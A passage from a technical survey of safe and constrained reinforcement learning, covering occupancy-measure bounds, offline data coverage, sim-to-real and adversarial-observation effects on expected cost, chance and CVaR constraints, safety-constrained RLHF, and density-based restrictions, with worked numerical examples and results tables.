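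Successive steps of an episode depend on each other, so they can't be counted as independent draws, even though doing so would cut the work a hundredfold. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of taking a wrong turn at the first step, after which it spends the rest of the episode in a hazard. Six episodes of 1,000 steps give 6,000 recorded pairs but only six chances to see a wrong turn. The probability that the robot avoids the wrong turn in all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If it does, the formula would put the high-cost share below 0.05%, when it is about 10%.

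Episodes are independent if each one starts afresh, so an engineer can test expected cost directly from each episode's discounted cost. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with a betting argument. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each episode, bets part of it that the discounted cost will be below the budget. If the policy's expected cost is at or above the budget, these bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the engineer can accept the policy with 95% confidence. The engineer can check after every episode without weakening this result.

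The number of episodes needed to certify a policy depends on its slack. For γ = 0.99, M = 1 and b = 10, the formula gives an average of at least 135 episodes for a slack of 4 and at least 540 for a slack of 1. If the cost varies a lot between episodes, the number grows with the inverse square of the slack, so a policy that uses almost the whole budget is very hard to certify.

### Data from another policy

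In offline learning, the data come from a different policy than the one under test. Let d_data be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and suppose that d_π is at most K times d_data at every pair. Adding up this inequality over H gives

**m_π ≤ K·m_data.**

The smallest K that satisfies the inequality is the *coverage coefficient*, which Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) call the concentrability coefficient in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. It is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1. If 0.5% of the data lie in H and K is 10, the policy's high-cost share is at most 5%, just below the 5.3% limit that guarantees feasibility for β = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and M = 1. At K = 20 the bound rises to 10%, which no longer guarantees feasibility, and at K = 200 it reaches 100%, which every policy satisfies.

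Coefficients of this size arise easily. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions with two exits each, and the data come from a policy that picks exits at random. Only one episode in 1,024 follows a given route, so a policy that always takes that route has a K of at least 1,024. If the data lack even one pair that the policy visits, K is infinite.

Poor coverage also multiplies sampling error. To show that m_π is at most 0.0005 when K is 20, the engineer must show that m_data is at most 0.000025, which takes about 120,000 independent draws instead of 6,000. K depends on d_π, which nobody knows exactly. Ko and colleagues assume a known upper limit on K for an optimal policy.

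*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) uses a different coefficient, C, the root mean square of d_π/d_data over the data. A few poorly covered pairs raise C less than they raise K. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m_π is at most C√m_data, so C gives weaker protection against rare events. With C = 3 and 0.5% of the data in H, the limit on m_π is 21%.

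Coverage also matters during training. Many algorithms raise or lower a penalty according to the estimated cost of the current policy. Before reaching a good policy, training may pass through policies that visit state-action pairs missing from the data. The cost estimates for those policies are unreliable, so the penalty can move in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues therefore require the data to cover every candidate policy well.

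Ko and colleagues require it only for an optimal policy. In the linear program, they write each visit frequency as the data's frequency times an unknown weight, which turns the program's sums into averages over the dataset. Their policy may exceed the budget by a small error, and halving that error takes about four times as much data. Hong and colleagues remove such an excess by training with a stricter budget. For example, if the error is at most 1 and the real budget is 10, they train with a budget of 9. Both results assume that the pairs in the dataset are independent draws, but the pairs in logged episodes are not.

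An engineer who can still run the old policy can also use its episodes to test a new policy before running it in the real environment, as Tangri and Calliess do. They weight each step's cost by the probability of the actions so far under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. The average of these weighted costs equals the new policy's expected cost, and the betting test applies to it. The weights can become huge when the policies differ, so the method caps them. If the cap takes effect, the test underestimates the cost and loses its guarantee.

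### When the dynamics change

Now keep the policy and change the environment. Suppose that for every state and action, the old and new probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. As with action differences, compare two runs side by side, now one in each environment. They separate at each transition with probability at most ε, and a separation after step k affects only the steps from k+1 on, whose total weight is γᵏ⁺¹. Adding εγᵏ⁺¹ over all k gives

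**TV(d_π, d′_π) ≤ γε/(1−γ)**  and  J′_C(π) ≤ J_C(π) + Mγε/(1−γ)²,

where the prime marks the new environment.

When γ = 0.99, M = 1 and ε = 0.001, expected cost may rise by up to 9.9. With a budget of 10, a policy is certain to remain feasible only if it cost at most 0.1 in the old environment. The high-cost share may rise by up to 9.9 percentage points, almost twice the 5.3% allowance from the earlier example.

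Researchers call this bound on cost the *simulation lemma*, since the old environment is often a simulator. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that the bound counts some errors twice, because it ignores the fact that two runs that have already separated cannot separate again. The runs are still together at step t with probability at least (1−ε)ᵗ, and accounting for this lowers the limit on the increase from 9.9 to 9.0. The correction matters more for large errors. At ε = 0.02, the simple formula allows an increase of 198, although no policy can cost more than 100. The corrected limit is 66.

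Lobel and Parr also prove that no general bound can be lower than theirs. In the worst case, a robot drives at no cost in the simulator, but in reality it slips into a ditch with probability 0.001 at each step and stays there forever, incurring a cost of 1 per step.

Most errors raise expected cost by far less. If the robot gets out of the ditch after one step, the increase is about 0.1 instead of 9.0. An error that moves the robot between two equally safe places does not raise expected cost.

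Errors in places that the policy never visits don't matter either, yet a single worst-case ε includes them. Tangri and Calliess replace it with the average error over the policy's visits in the simulator. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.1 on an icy patch where the policy spends 0.1% of its time, and right everywhere else. The average error is 0.0001, so the cost rises by at most 0.99, while the worst-case formula with ε = 0.1 gives 990. A difference between the simulator's starting distribution and the real one adds to the bound. With these values of γ and M, a TV of 0.01 between them adds 1. Using the average still requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is in each place.

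### Overestimating the cost

A learner can satisfy the constraint without knowing the dynamics by raising its cost estimate for every policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, an algorithm that adds two amounts to the estimated cost of each state-action pair, one for uncertainty about the cost itself and one for uncertainty about the transitions. Both amounts shrink as the learner visits the pair more often. With high probability, a policy's expected cost under these raised estimates is at least its true expected cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the raised estimates also meets it under the true costs and dynamics.

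When data are scarce early in learning, the upper bound on expected cost exceeds the budget for almost every policy. DOPE+ therefore needs a starting policy whose expected cost is known and strictly below the budget. Given such a policy, it has a high probability of keeping expected cost within the budget in every episode. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best feasible policy, grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the starting policy's slack, the gap between its expected cost and the budget, so halving the slack doubles the bound.

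The constants in the proof are so large that, in a task with 10 states and 10 steps per episode, one term in the added cost stays above 1, the largest true cost of a step, until a pair has been visited more than two billion times. Scaling this term down makes the algorithm usable, but the proof no longer applies.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies a rule that explores by switching at random between the starting policy and a new one. Suppose the budget is 10, the starting policy costs 6, and the new policy might cost as much as 30. Running the new policy in a sixth of the episodes keeps the average cost to at most 5/6 × 6 + 1/6 × 30 = 10. Once more data lower the upper estimate to 12, the new policy can run in two thirds of the episodes. The guarantee averages over the random choice, so an episode with the new policy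 may have an expected cost above the budget.

If the starting policy has little slack, this rule makes slow progress. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, without breaking the constraint during the search. For a starting slack of 0.1, a largest possible slack of 1 and a million episodes, this lowers the regret bound from about 10,000 to about 1,010, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that no safe algorithm can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

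The table shows how the guarantee depends on what the learner is given. All the results hold with high probability, provided that the transition probabilities are fixed and there are finitely many states and actions.

| Given at the start | Constraint violation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No safe policy | Total grows with the square root of the number of episodes | OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm listed by Yu and colleagues |
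| No safe policy, but one with slack exists | Total stays below a constant | Li and colleagues |
| A policy with slack, cost unknown | None in any episode | Li and colleagues |
| A policy with slack and a known limit on its cost | None in any episode | Zuo and Stradi |

Designers who train in a simulator can inflate costs too. *Domain randomisation*, a common practice, trains the policy in many simulators with randomly varied physics. This keeps only the average cost over the simulators within budget, and the real robot's cost may be higher. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, which steers the policy away from situations the simulators predict poorly.

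Policies trained only in simulation ran on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. On both machines, SPiDR's policies met the constraint, while those trained with plain domain randomisation violated it despite having met it in simulation. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because its slower policies overshot the target less often.

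SPiDR's proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the simulators' true error, which a designer cannot check without real data. If all the simulators share the same mistake, their predictions match and the penalty may be close to zero.

Tangri and Calliess compared SPiDR with Dejavu, their method that admits a new policy only after it passes the betting test. They used three tasks and 20 random seeds, with an overoptimistic simulator for training and a second simulation in place of reality. Both methods stayed safe. Dejavu earned more reward but used as many as 10 million steps of "real" data, while SPiDR used none but needed a separately tuned penalty for each task. Dejavu limits the chance that it ever deploys an infeasible policy, here to 10%. This guarantee holds however bad the simulator is, but only while the real dynamics stay fixed, so it no longer applies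 if, for example, the floor becomes slippery after the test.

### Corrupted observations

A dirty camera or an attacker can raise the cost even if the policy and the dynamics stay the same. The policy picks an action for the state it observes, but the robot carries it out in its actual state. In effect, the robot follows a different policy with its own occupancy measure, so the earlier bound for action differences applies. Expected cost can rise by as much as Mε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the average TV between the corrupted and the intended actions.

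Random noise rarely does that much harm, because it spreads the differences over many states. An attacker can concentrate them in states where a small change in action leads into H. A robot that normally passes 5 cm from a hazard will drive into it if its position reading is off by 10 cm in the wrong direction.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to withstand errors that build up over time, such as a position signal that drifts a little further each step. For each state, the method works out which actions the policy might take if the observation were off by up to a set distance. A neural network estimates the expected cost if the policy took the worst of these actions at every step, and the constraint applies to that estimate. Two further constraints, on how the reward varies over time, are meant to keep an attacker from finding predictable patterns.

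The experiments use a simulated ball and a simulated car. In the Circle task the agent moves around a central hazard, and in the Run task it must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. The table gives the average cost, over 50 episodes and 10 random seeds, under a drifting attack designed to raise cost and lower reward.

| Training | Ball, Circle | Ball, Run | Car, Circle | Car, Run |
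|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.44 | 241.54 | 2.72 | 30.78 |
| With random noise | 72.80 | 140.37 | 38.42 | 34.52 |
| Against a cost-maximising attacker | 25.32 | 29.32 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| TCRL | 3.84 | 1.56 | 2.38 | 0.18 |

TCRL has the lowest cost in every column, by a wide margin for the ball. For the car in the Circle task, its lead over unprotected training is much smaller than the standard deviations of the results, which are 1.53 and 3.41.

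The ranking depends on the attack. Against an attacker that maximises cost without the drift, the policies trained on that attack did better than TCRL in all four tasks. For the ball in the Circle task, for example, their cost was 8.58, compared with 15.56 for TCRL. TCRL's costs were also higher under this attack than under the drifting one in every task, so the table does not show TCRL's worst case. Surprisingly, TCRL earned more reward under the drifting attack than under no attack.

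Xu and colleagues define the worst-case cost with a maximum over the possible actions, but the training loss printed in their paper takes a minimum, which would estimate the lowest cost instead of the highest. If their code uses that loss, something other than worst-case training must explain the low costs.

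## What expected cost does not say about single episodes

The bounds so far limit the average cost over many episodes. A passenger or a patient goes through one episode, and two policies with identical visit frequencies can lead to very different outcomes for that person.

### Same frequencies, different episodes

Suppose a task has one state and a discount factor of 0.99. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action that costs 0 and a risky one that costs 1. Expert A picks one action at the start of each episode and repeats it at every step, choosing the risky one with probability 0.1. Policy B chooses again at each step, taking the risky action with probability 0.1. On average, both spend 10% of their discounted time on the risky action, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, 0.1 × 1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

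No episode of Expert A costs 10. Nine in ten cost nothing and one in ten costs 100. Policy B's episodes mostly cost about 10, because many independent choices even out. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean. The cost at step t lies between 0 and γᵗ, so for Policy B

P(cost ≥ 20) ≤ exp(−2 · 10² / Σₜ γ²ᵗ) = exp(−200/50.25) ≈ 1.9%.

The true probability is far lower, since the standard deviation of B's cost is only 2.1.

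Whether A or B is more dangerous depends on how many risky steps are enough to cause a disaster. If one is enough, A is much safer, because B takes at least one in practically every episode.

| Measure | Expert A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an episode costs more than 20 | 10% | at most 1.9% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 100 | about 14 |
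| Chance of any risky step | 10% | almost 100% |
| Largest cost of one step | 1 | 1 |

Expected cost does limit single episodes a little. By Markov's inequality, if a policy has an expected cost of 10, at most half of its episodes can cost 20 or more. The worst tenth of its episodes can average at most 100, and policy A reaches that limit.

### Where the difference comes from

Expert A needs memory because it has to stick to its first choice. It could instead be a mixture of two experts, one always safe and one always risky, with one of them chosen at random for each episode. Two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure must have the same distribution over episodes, because the occupancy measure fixes a memoryless policy's action probabilities in every state it visits.

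As the discussion of copying showed, for any policy with memory there is a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies, but their episodes can differ. In an example from *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022), an agent repeats one action exactly n times and then stops, so all its episodes are equally long, while the matching memoryless policy stops at random and its episodes vary in length. The paper also proves that the memoryless policy can reproduce any finite stretch of the original's behaviour, though perhaps very rarely. Policy B can take 100 risky steps in a row, as A does in a tenth of its episodes, but only with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

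Choosing a policy at random before each episode is not in itself the problem. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) shows that, when episodes have a fixed length, the agent can toss a coin for every state at every step in advance and then follow the resulting plan. Each coin decides at most one action, so the episodes have the same distribution as if the agent had tossed the coins along the way. Expert A differs because it uses one coin for the whole episode.

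The environment can link the steps too. In the three-state task described earlier, the first action determines the cost of every later step. The expert in that task has no memory, yet it incurs a cost of 99 in one episode out of ten and no cost in the rest, which gives an expected cost of 9.9. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* addresses this problem for long-run averages by requiring the average cost to stay within the limit with probability one. If any policy meets that requirement, some memoryless policy meets it with nearly the best possible reward.

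### The chance of ever entering the high-cost set

The high-cost share m does give a bound on the chance that an episode enters H at all. The probability of entering H at one or more of the first T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities of being there at each step. The discount weight of each of those steps is at least γᵀ⁻¹, so

P(entry within T steps) ≤ Σₜ₍ₜ₌₀ to T−1₎ Pr((sₜ,aₜ) ∈ H) ≤ γ^−(T−1) Σₜ γᵗ Pr((sₜ,aₜ) ∈ H) = **γ^−(T−1) · m/(1−γ)**.

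Suppose m = 0.0005, the share that guaranteed feasibility earlier when steps cost up to 100. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the bound is 2.70 × 0.05 = 13.5%, so a policy that is certain to meet its budget might still enter H in as many as 13.5% of runs. The bound is exact for a policy that enters H only at the last of the 100 steps and never returns.

With discounting, the bound loosens quickly as episodes get longer, and at 300 steps it exceeds 100%. With undiscounted frequencies over an episode of T steps, the bound is Tm, or 5% for 100 steps and 15% for 300. If the episode never ends, the probability of entry can be anywhere from m to 1. It is m for Expert A and 1 for Policy B.

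### Limiting the chance of a violation

A *chance constraint* requires the probability of any violation in an episode to be at most δ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) states that such constraints are hard to solve directly, so most methods use assumptions or approximations. One substitute is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. This implies the chance constraint by the argument just given, but it can be far too strict. In episodes of 100 steps, Expert A meets a chance constraint of 10%, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is 10, which is 100 times the substitute's limit of 0.1.

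*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows how discounting weakens the guarantee when a limit on expected cost replaces a limit on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the average expected cost per step is limited to δ/N for episodes of N steps. Without discounting, this keeps the probability of any unsafe step in an episode at or below δ. With γ = 0.99 and N = 100, setting δ to 5% only guarantees a probability of at most 8.6%, so a designer who wants 5% has to set δ to 2.9%.

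They accept this loss because discounting worked better when they trained a humanoid robot and a drone. Imposing the chance constraint directly tended to stall learning, they suspect because the signal is sparse, recording only whether each episode contains a violation. A chance constraint also doesn't limit how bad a violation can be. It doesn't distinguish a policy that touches the edge of a hazard in 5% of episodes from one that stays at its centre for the rest of the episode in 5% of episodes.

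### Limiting the worst episodes

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth. If the average over the worst tenth must stay within the budget, at most one episode in ten can exceed the budget, and the expected cost also stays within it.

In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured the lost reward in a small ten-step task. The best unconstrained policy earns a reward of 25 at a cost of 25. They set a cost limit of 15 and searched for the best policies with and without access to the cost accumulated so far.

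| The limit of 15 applies to the average of | Reward, memoryless policy | Reward, policy that tracks its cost |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| The worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| The worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

A memoryless policy gives up 37% of its reward to limit the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. A policy that tracks its accumulated cost gives up only 7%, because it can take risks while that cost is low and become cautious later. Memory here makes cost more even across episodes, although it had the opposite effect for Expert A. In the one-state task, an agent that counts steps could take the risky action at every tenth step, starting with the tenth, and incur a cost of 9.6 in every episode.

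The same idea can enforce a budget in every episode instead of on average. The designer adds the remaining budget to the state, starting at b. After each step, the agent subtracts that step's cost and divides the result by γ. Wachi and colleagues show that the total cost stays within budget if and only if no step costs more than the budget remaining at that step. They warn that requiring a constraint to hold with certainty usually lowers the reward.

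Limits on the cost of single episodes also make the problem harder to solve. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy under expected-cost limits in polynomial time, as McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The problem becomes NP-hard if the limits are on the chance of exceeding a budget or on the total cost in every episode. McMahan gives an efficient algorithm that allows a small error. For problems with finitely many states, its policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed each limit by up to a chosen ε. The algorithm divides the remaining budget among the possible next states and rounds the amounts to reduce the number of possible divisions.

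### Limiting the worst step

If no step may ever cost more than τ, the policy must never enter H. Occupancy alone can express this requirement, because the probability of entering H is zero exactly when m = 0. If the transitions are known, the designer can set d(s,a) = 0 for every pair in H and solve the same linear program.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls limits on every step significantly harder than cumulative ones, because the policy must stay in the safe region regardless of random outcomes. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to handle. The two views are compatible if we separate checking from learning. An agent that knows which actions are safe can check them one step at a time, but an agent without a model may have to learn which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones.

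*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies the *peak cost*, the largest cost of any step in an episode. It shows that the usual penalty methods can fail when a constraint limits the expected peak. In its counterexample, γ is 0.9 and the agent can either stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, and then choose again. The expected peak cannot exceed 0.4. Continuing even once makes the peak 0.5, so the agent must stop at its first choice with probability at least 0.2.

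The best memoryless policy stops with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 25.7. For the shortcut robot, the dual program certified the best policy by giving a ceiling equal to its reward. Here the ceiling is 64.8. (The printed proof arrives at a multiplier of −152, although multipliers cannot be negative. This is a sign error, and correcting it gives 152 and the same ceiling.)

The gap disappears if the agent can behave like Expert A. If it stops at once in 20% of episodes and continues forever in the rest, its expected peak is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its reward is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.8, exactly the ceiling. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure also earns 64.8. But it stops with a probability of only 0.024 at each step, so nearly all its episodes include a decision to continue, and its expected peak is 0.488. Only the first policy is feasible, so no condition on visit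 frequencies alone can express this constraint.

A limit on the expected peak is still a limit on an average. The policies that earn 25.7 and 64.8 each incur a cost above 0.4 in 80% of their episodes. If no episode may incur a cost above 0.4, the agent has to stop immediately and earns 4.

For training, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the penalty with a rule that improves either reward or peak cost at each update, depending on which is more pressing. They also vary gravity at random to prepare the policy for changed dynamics. One test task is to balance a pole on a cart that should stay within 1 unit of the centre. The limit on peak cost was loose, since a peak of 2 allowed the cart to drift twice as far as intended. When gravity varied more strongly than in training, a standard method that limits cumulative cost broke this limit, while their policy had a peak cost of zero, which means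 the cart stayed inside the intended region. In a second task, with a simulated running robot, the cost is the amount by which the largest motor torque exceeds 0.5. When gravity varied somewhat less than in training, the policy kept its peak below the limit of 0.1 and earned the highest reward in the test.

### Do imitators inherit the expert's worst episodes?

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compares experts with imitators trained by GAIL on five simulated movement tasks. The table gives the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. Cost here is the task reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better and most values are negative. The paper's own method, also called RAIL, adds a CVaR penalty to GAIL.

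| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

The GAIL imitators had worse tails than the experts on every task except Walker. RAIL improved on GAIL in all five tasks and beat the expert in three. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five episodes, and small differences such as the one between RAIL and the expert on Humanoid mean little.

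These experts were ordinary neural-network policies without memory, so matching their visit frequencies exactly would have reproduced their tails too. The heavier tails therefore come from imperfect copying. If an expert has memory, the imitator's tails can differ from the expert's even when their visit frequencies match exactly. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that an imitator trained only on averages cannot be relied on to match the expert's tail risk, and it builds tail risk into the training objective.

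### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Developers of language models also use expected-cost limits to control harmful answers while training for helpfulness. A cost model scores each answer, with a score above 0 meaning the answer is harmful, and the average score must not exceed 0. Unlike the costs considered so far, these scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer scores −10 and another 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although the second answer is harmful.

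RePO replaces every negative score with 0 before averaging. The two answers then average 2.5, and the average can reach 0 only if every answer is safe. More generally, if a cost is never negative, limiting its expected value to zero requires it to be zero in every case.

The table shows results for two models. SafeRLHF and SACPO are methods that limit the average score.

| Model | Training | Average score | Share of safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
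|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | – |
| | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

On Llama3.2-3B, SafeRLHF stayed well within the limit on average cost, yet almost a quarter of its answers were harmful. RePO had the highest share of safe answers on both models, but 4% of its answers on one model and 9% on the other were still harmful by the cost model's standard. RePO also had the lowest average scores, so some of its advantage may come from stronger overall pressure towards safety. The guarantee for every answer needs a penalty that can grow without limit, but Peng and colleagues cap it in practice.

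*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) deliberately limits the average cost. It argues that enforcing safety for each answer would mean optimising against the worst possible one, which makes training brittle. It replaces negative values with 0 only after averaging, so two answers scoring −10 and 5 would incur no penalty because their average is negative.

### Harms that add up

For some harms, an average is the right thing to limit. If the risky action in the one-state task wears down a machine that runs 10,000 independent episodes, the expected total wear is 100,000 under either policy. The standard deviation of the total is 3,000 for Expert A and about 210 for Policy B. A's total will rarely differ from the expected total by more than 6%, so an owner who pays for repairs in proportion to wear has little reason to prefer B.

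This works because one machine goes through all the episodes and only the total matters. If each episode is a different patient's exposure to a toxic drug, one patient in ten bears all of Expert A's cost, and sparing the other nine does not reduce the harm to that patient. A single dose can also do lasting damage, which is why *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* lists a maximum dose per step as an example of a limit that must always hold.

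Even a cumulative quantity may need a limit in every episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A car that meets this limit only on average will sometimes run out of power on the road. McMahan suggests different kinds of limits for different harms from the same vehicle: fuel use must stay within its limit at all times, carbon dioxide emissions only on average, and wear with a specified probability. The probability limit, called a chance constraint, suits wear when a part fails beyond a certain point, while a limit on the average is enough when wear only raises repair costs in proportion.

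## Experiments that restrict where a policy goes

In the linear program, a cap on visits to a state acts as a penalty on that state's reward. Researchers have since built training methods that restrict visits when the transition probabilities are unknown.

### Capping visits during training

To enforce the visit limits of *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) assign a separate multiplier to each state's minimum and maximum *density* (its discounted number of visits). Their method, DCRL, repeats four steps:

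1. In each state, add the multiplier of the minimum to the reward and subtract the multiplier of the maximum.
2. Train a policy on this adjusted reward with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.
3. Run the policy and estimate its densities, counting a visit at step t as γᵗ.
4. Raise the multiplier of each broken limit in proportion to the violation, and lower the others towards zero.

Training ends when every limit holds and only limits without room to spare have positive multipliers.

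With the shortcut robot, this loop may never end. Suppose the crowded state has a cap of 10 discounted visits. The best policy always takes the shortcut and makes about 50 visits while the multiplier is below 1.02, but makes none when it is above 1.02. The multiplier therefore keeps crossing 1.02, and the robot takes the shortcut in about one round of training out of five. The average over rounds meets the cap exactly, but the policy from any one round either exceeds the cap or never visits the crowded state. The convergence proof by Qin and colleagues assumes a strongly convex objective, which rules out ties like the one between these two policies at 1.02. An ordinary sum of rewards is not strongly convex, so they suggest adding a term that is.

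One test simulates electric cars in Manhattan, on a map with 1,024 junctions and 137 charging stations. The cars must keep enough charge without overcrowding any station. These goals conflict because a car that charges for longer occupies the station for longer. Qin and colleagues compared DCRL with three methods that limit expected cost, including the one from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, and converted the density limits into cost limits for them. The cars kept enough charge under all four methods. The three cost-based methods overcrowded stations, while DCRL kept stations within their limits and earned the highest reward, averaged over ten trials.

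Since a single cost limit caps only the total, a cost-based method would need a separate cost for each station, which is impractical when many states have their own limits. Density limits help less when the requirement is a single total. In a Mars rover task that limits time in one dangerous area, DCRL and a cost-based method both met the limit and used similar amounts of energy. DCRL generally earned more reward on five standard robot tasks whose original limits were on expected cost. That gain must come from the training procedure, because a limit on expected cost is already a limit on a weighted sum of densities.

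Minimum densities are also useful, as in a delivery task where vans had to visit every service point often enough while driving as little as possible. With 100 service points and a minimum density of 0.5 at each, DCRL found a valid policy in 154 seconds. An alternative that searched for multipliers by random sampling had found no valid policy after ten minutes. DCRL does not guarantee safety during training, and Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early rounds.

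### Staying where the data are dense

In DCRL, someone has to set the limits. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, instead derive a restriction from the training data. A learned model can be badly wrong about situations that are rare in its training data, so their method keeps the agent to state-action pairs that are common there.

The obvious rule is to forbid any pair whose data density P(s,a) is below some minimum. This rule is short-sighted, because a familiar action can lead to a place where every available action is unfamiliar. A *Lyapunov density model* therefore scores a pair by the rarest pair that the agent will meet from there on, if it chooses its later actions as well as possible:

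**G(s,a) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ,aₜ).**

For example, suppose one action makes up 5% of the data but leads only to pairs that make up 0.1% each. A second action makes up 2% and leads into a loop of pairs that make up 2% each. A minimum density of 1% permits both actions at first. The first has G = −ln 0.001 = 6.9 and the second has G = −ln 0.02 = 3.9. The corresponding limit on G is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, which permits only the second.

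If the transitions are deterministic, repeated updates compute G. Each pair's value starts at −log P, and every update replaces it with the larger of −log P and the lowest value among the actions at the next state. If an agent takes an action whose G is below a limit, the next state therefore also has an action whose G is below that limit. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use in a similar way to prove that a system stays near a resting point.

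Planning further ahead with the simple density rule does not solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a task in which the rare pairs lie just beyond it. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent can go left or right along two equally familiar paths, and going right earns more reward. At the right-hand end, the data are spread over so many actions that each is rare. The planner goes right because the next ten steps all satisfy the density rule. With a limit on G, the agent goes left, where it can stay among pairs that each make up at least 1/22 of the data.

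Kang and colleagues tested a limit on G in planners that used a learned model of the dynamics. The tasks were to move a one-legged hopping robot to a target, land a spacecraft and control a patient's glucose. With the best threshold for each method and five random seeds, planners with the limit on G earned more reward than planners with a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement between several models, or no limit.

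Kang and colleagues use failures, such as the hopper falling over, as a sign that the agent has left familiar states, because the data consist mostly of states in which the agent has not failed. The experiments do not measure cost, and Kang and colleagues distinguish their goal of keeping learned controllers reliable from meeting physical safety constraints. The strictest limits made the hopper stand still, which is familiar and safe but does not complete the task.

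### Choosing a prompt from imagined runs

Han and colleagues apply this idea to a policy that has already been trained. Their method, SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), works with a *decision transformer*, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word. They add a component that predicts the next state, so the network can generate whole trajectories. SAS then selects a short piece of a generated trajectory and puts it before the real episode as a prompt, without changing the network's weights.

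SAS scores each imagined pair by its *energy*, E = −log ρ̂(s,a), where ρ̂ is the policy's occupancy as estimated by the network. Rare pairs have high energy. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Imagine five trajectories from the real starting state.
2. Find the highest energy in each trajectory, and choose the trajectory whose highest energy is lowest.
3. Cut out the five pairs that end at its highest-energy step, and use them as a provisional prompt.
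4. Imagine five more trajectories with this prompt. Choose one by a second test, and cut out its final prompt in the same way.
5. Run the policy in the real environment with the final prompt.

Suppose one imagined trajectory has energies of 2, 2 and 6, and another has energies of 4, 4 and 4. SAS chooses the second, although its average energy is higher, because its highest-energy step is less unusual.

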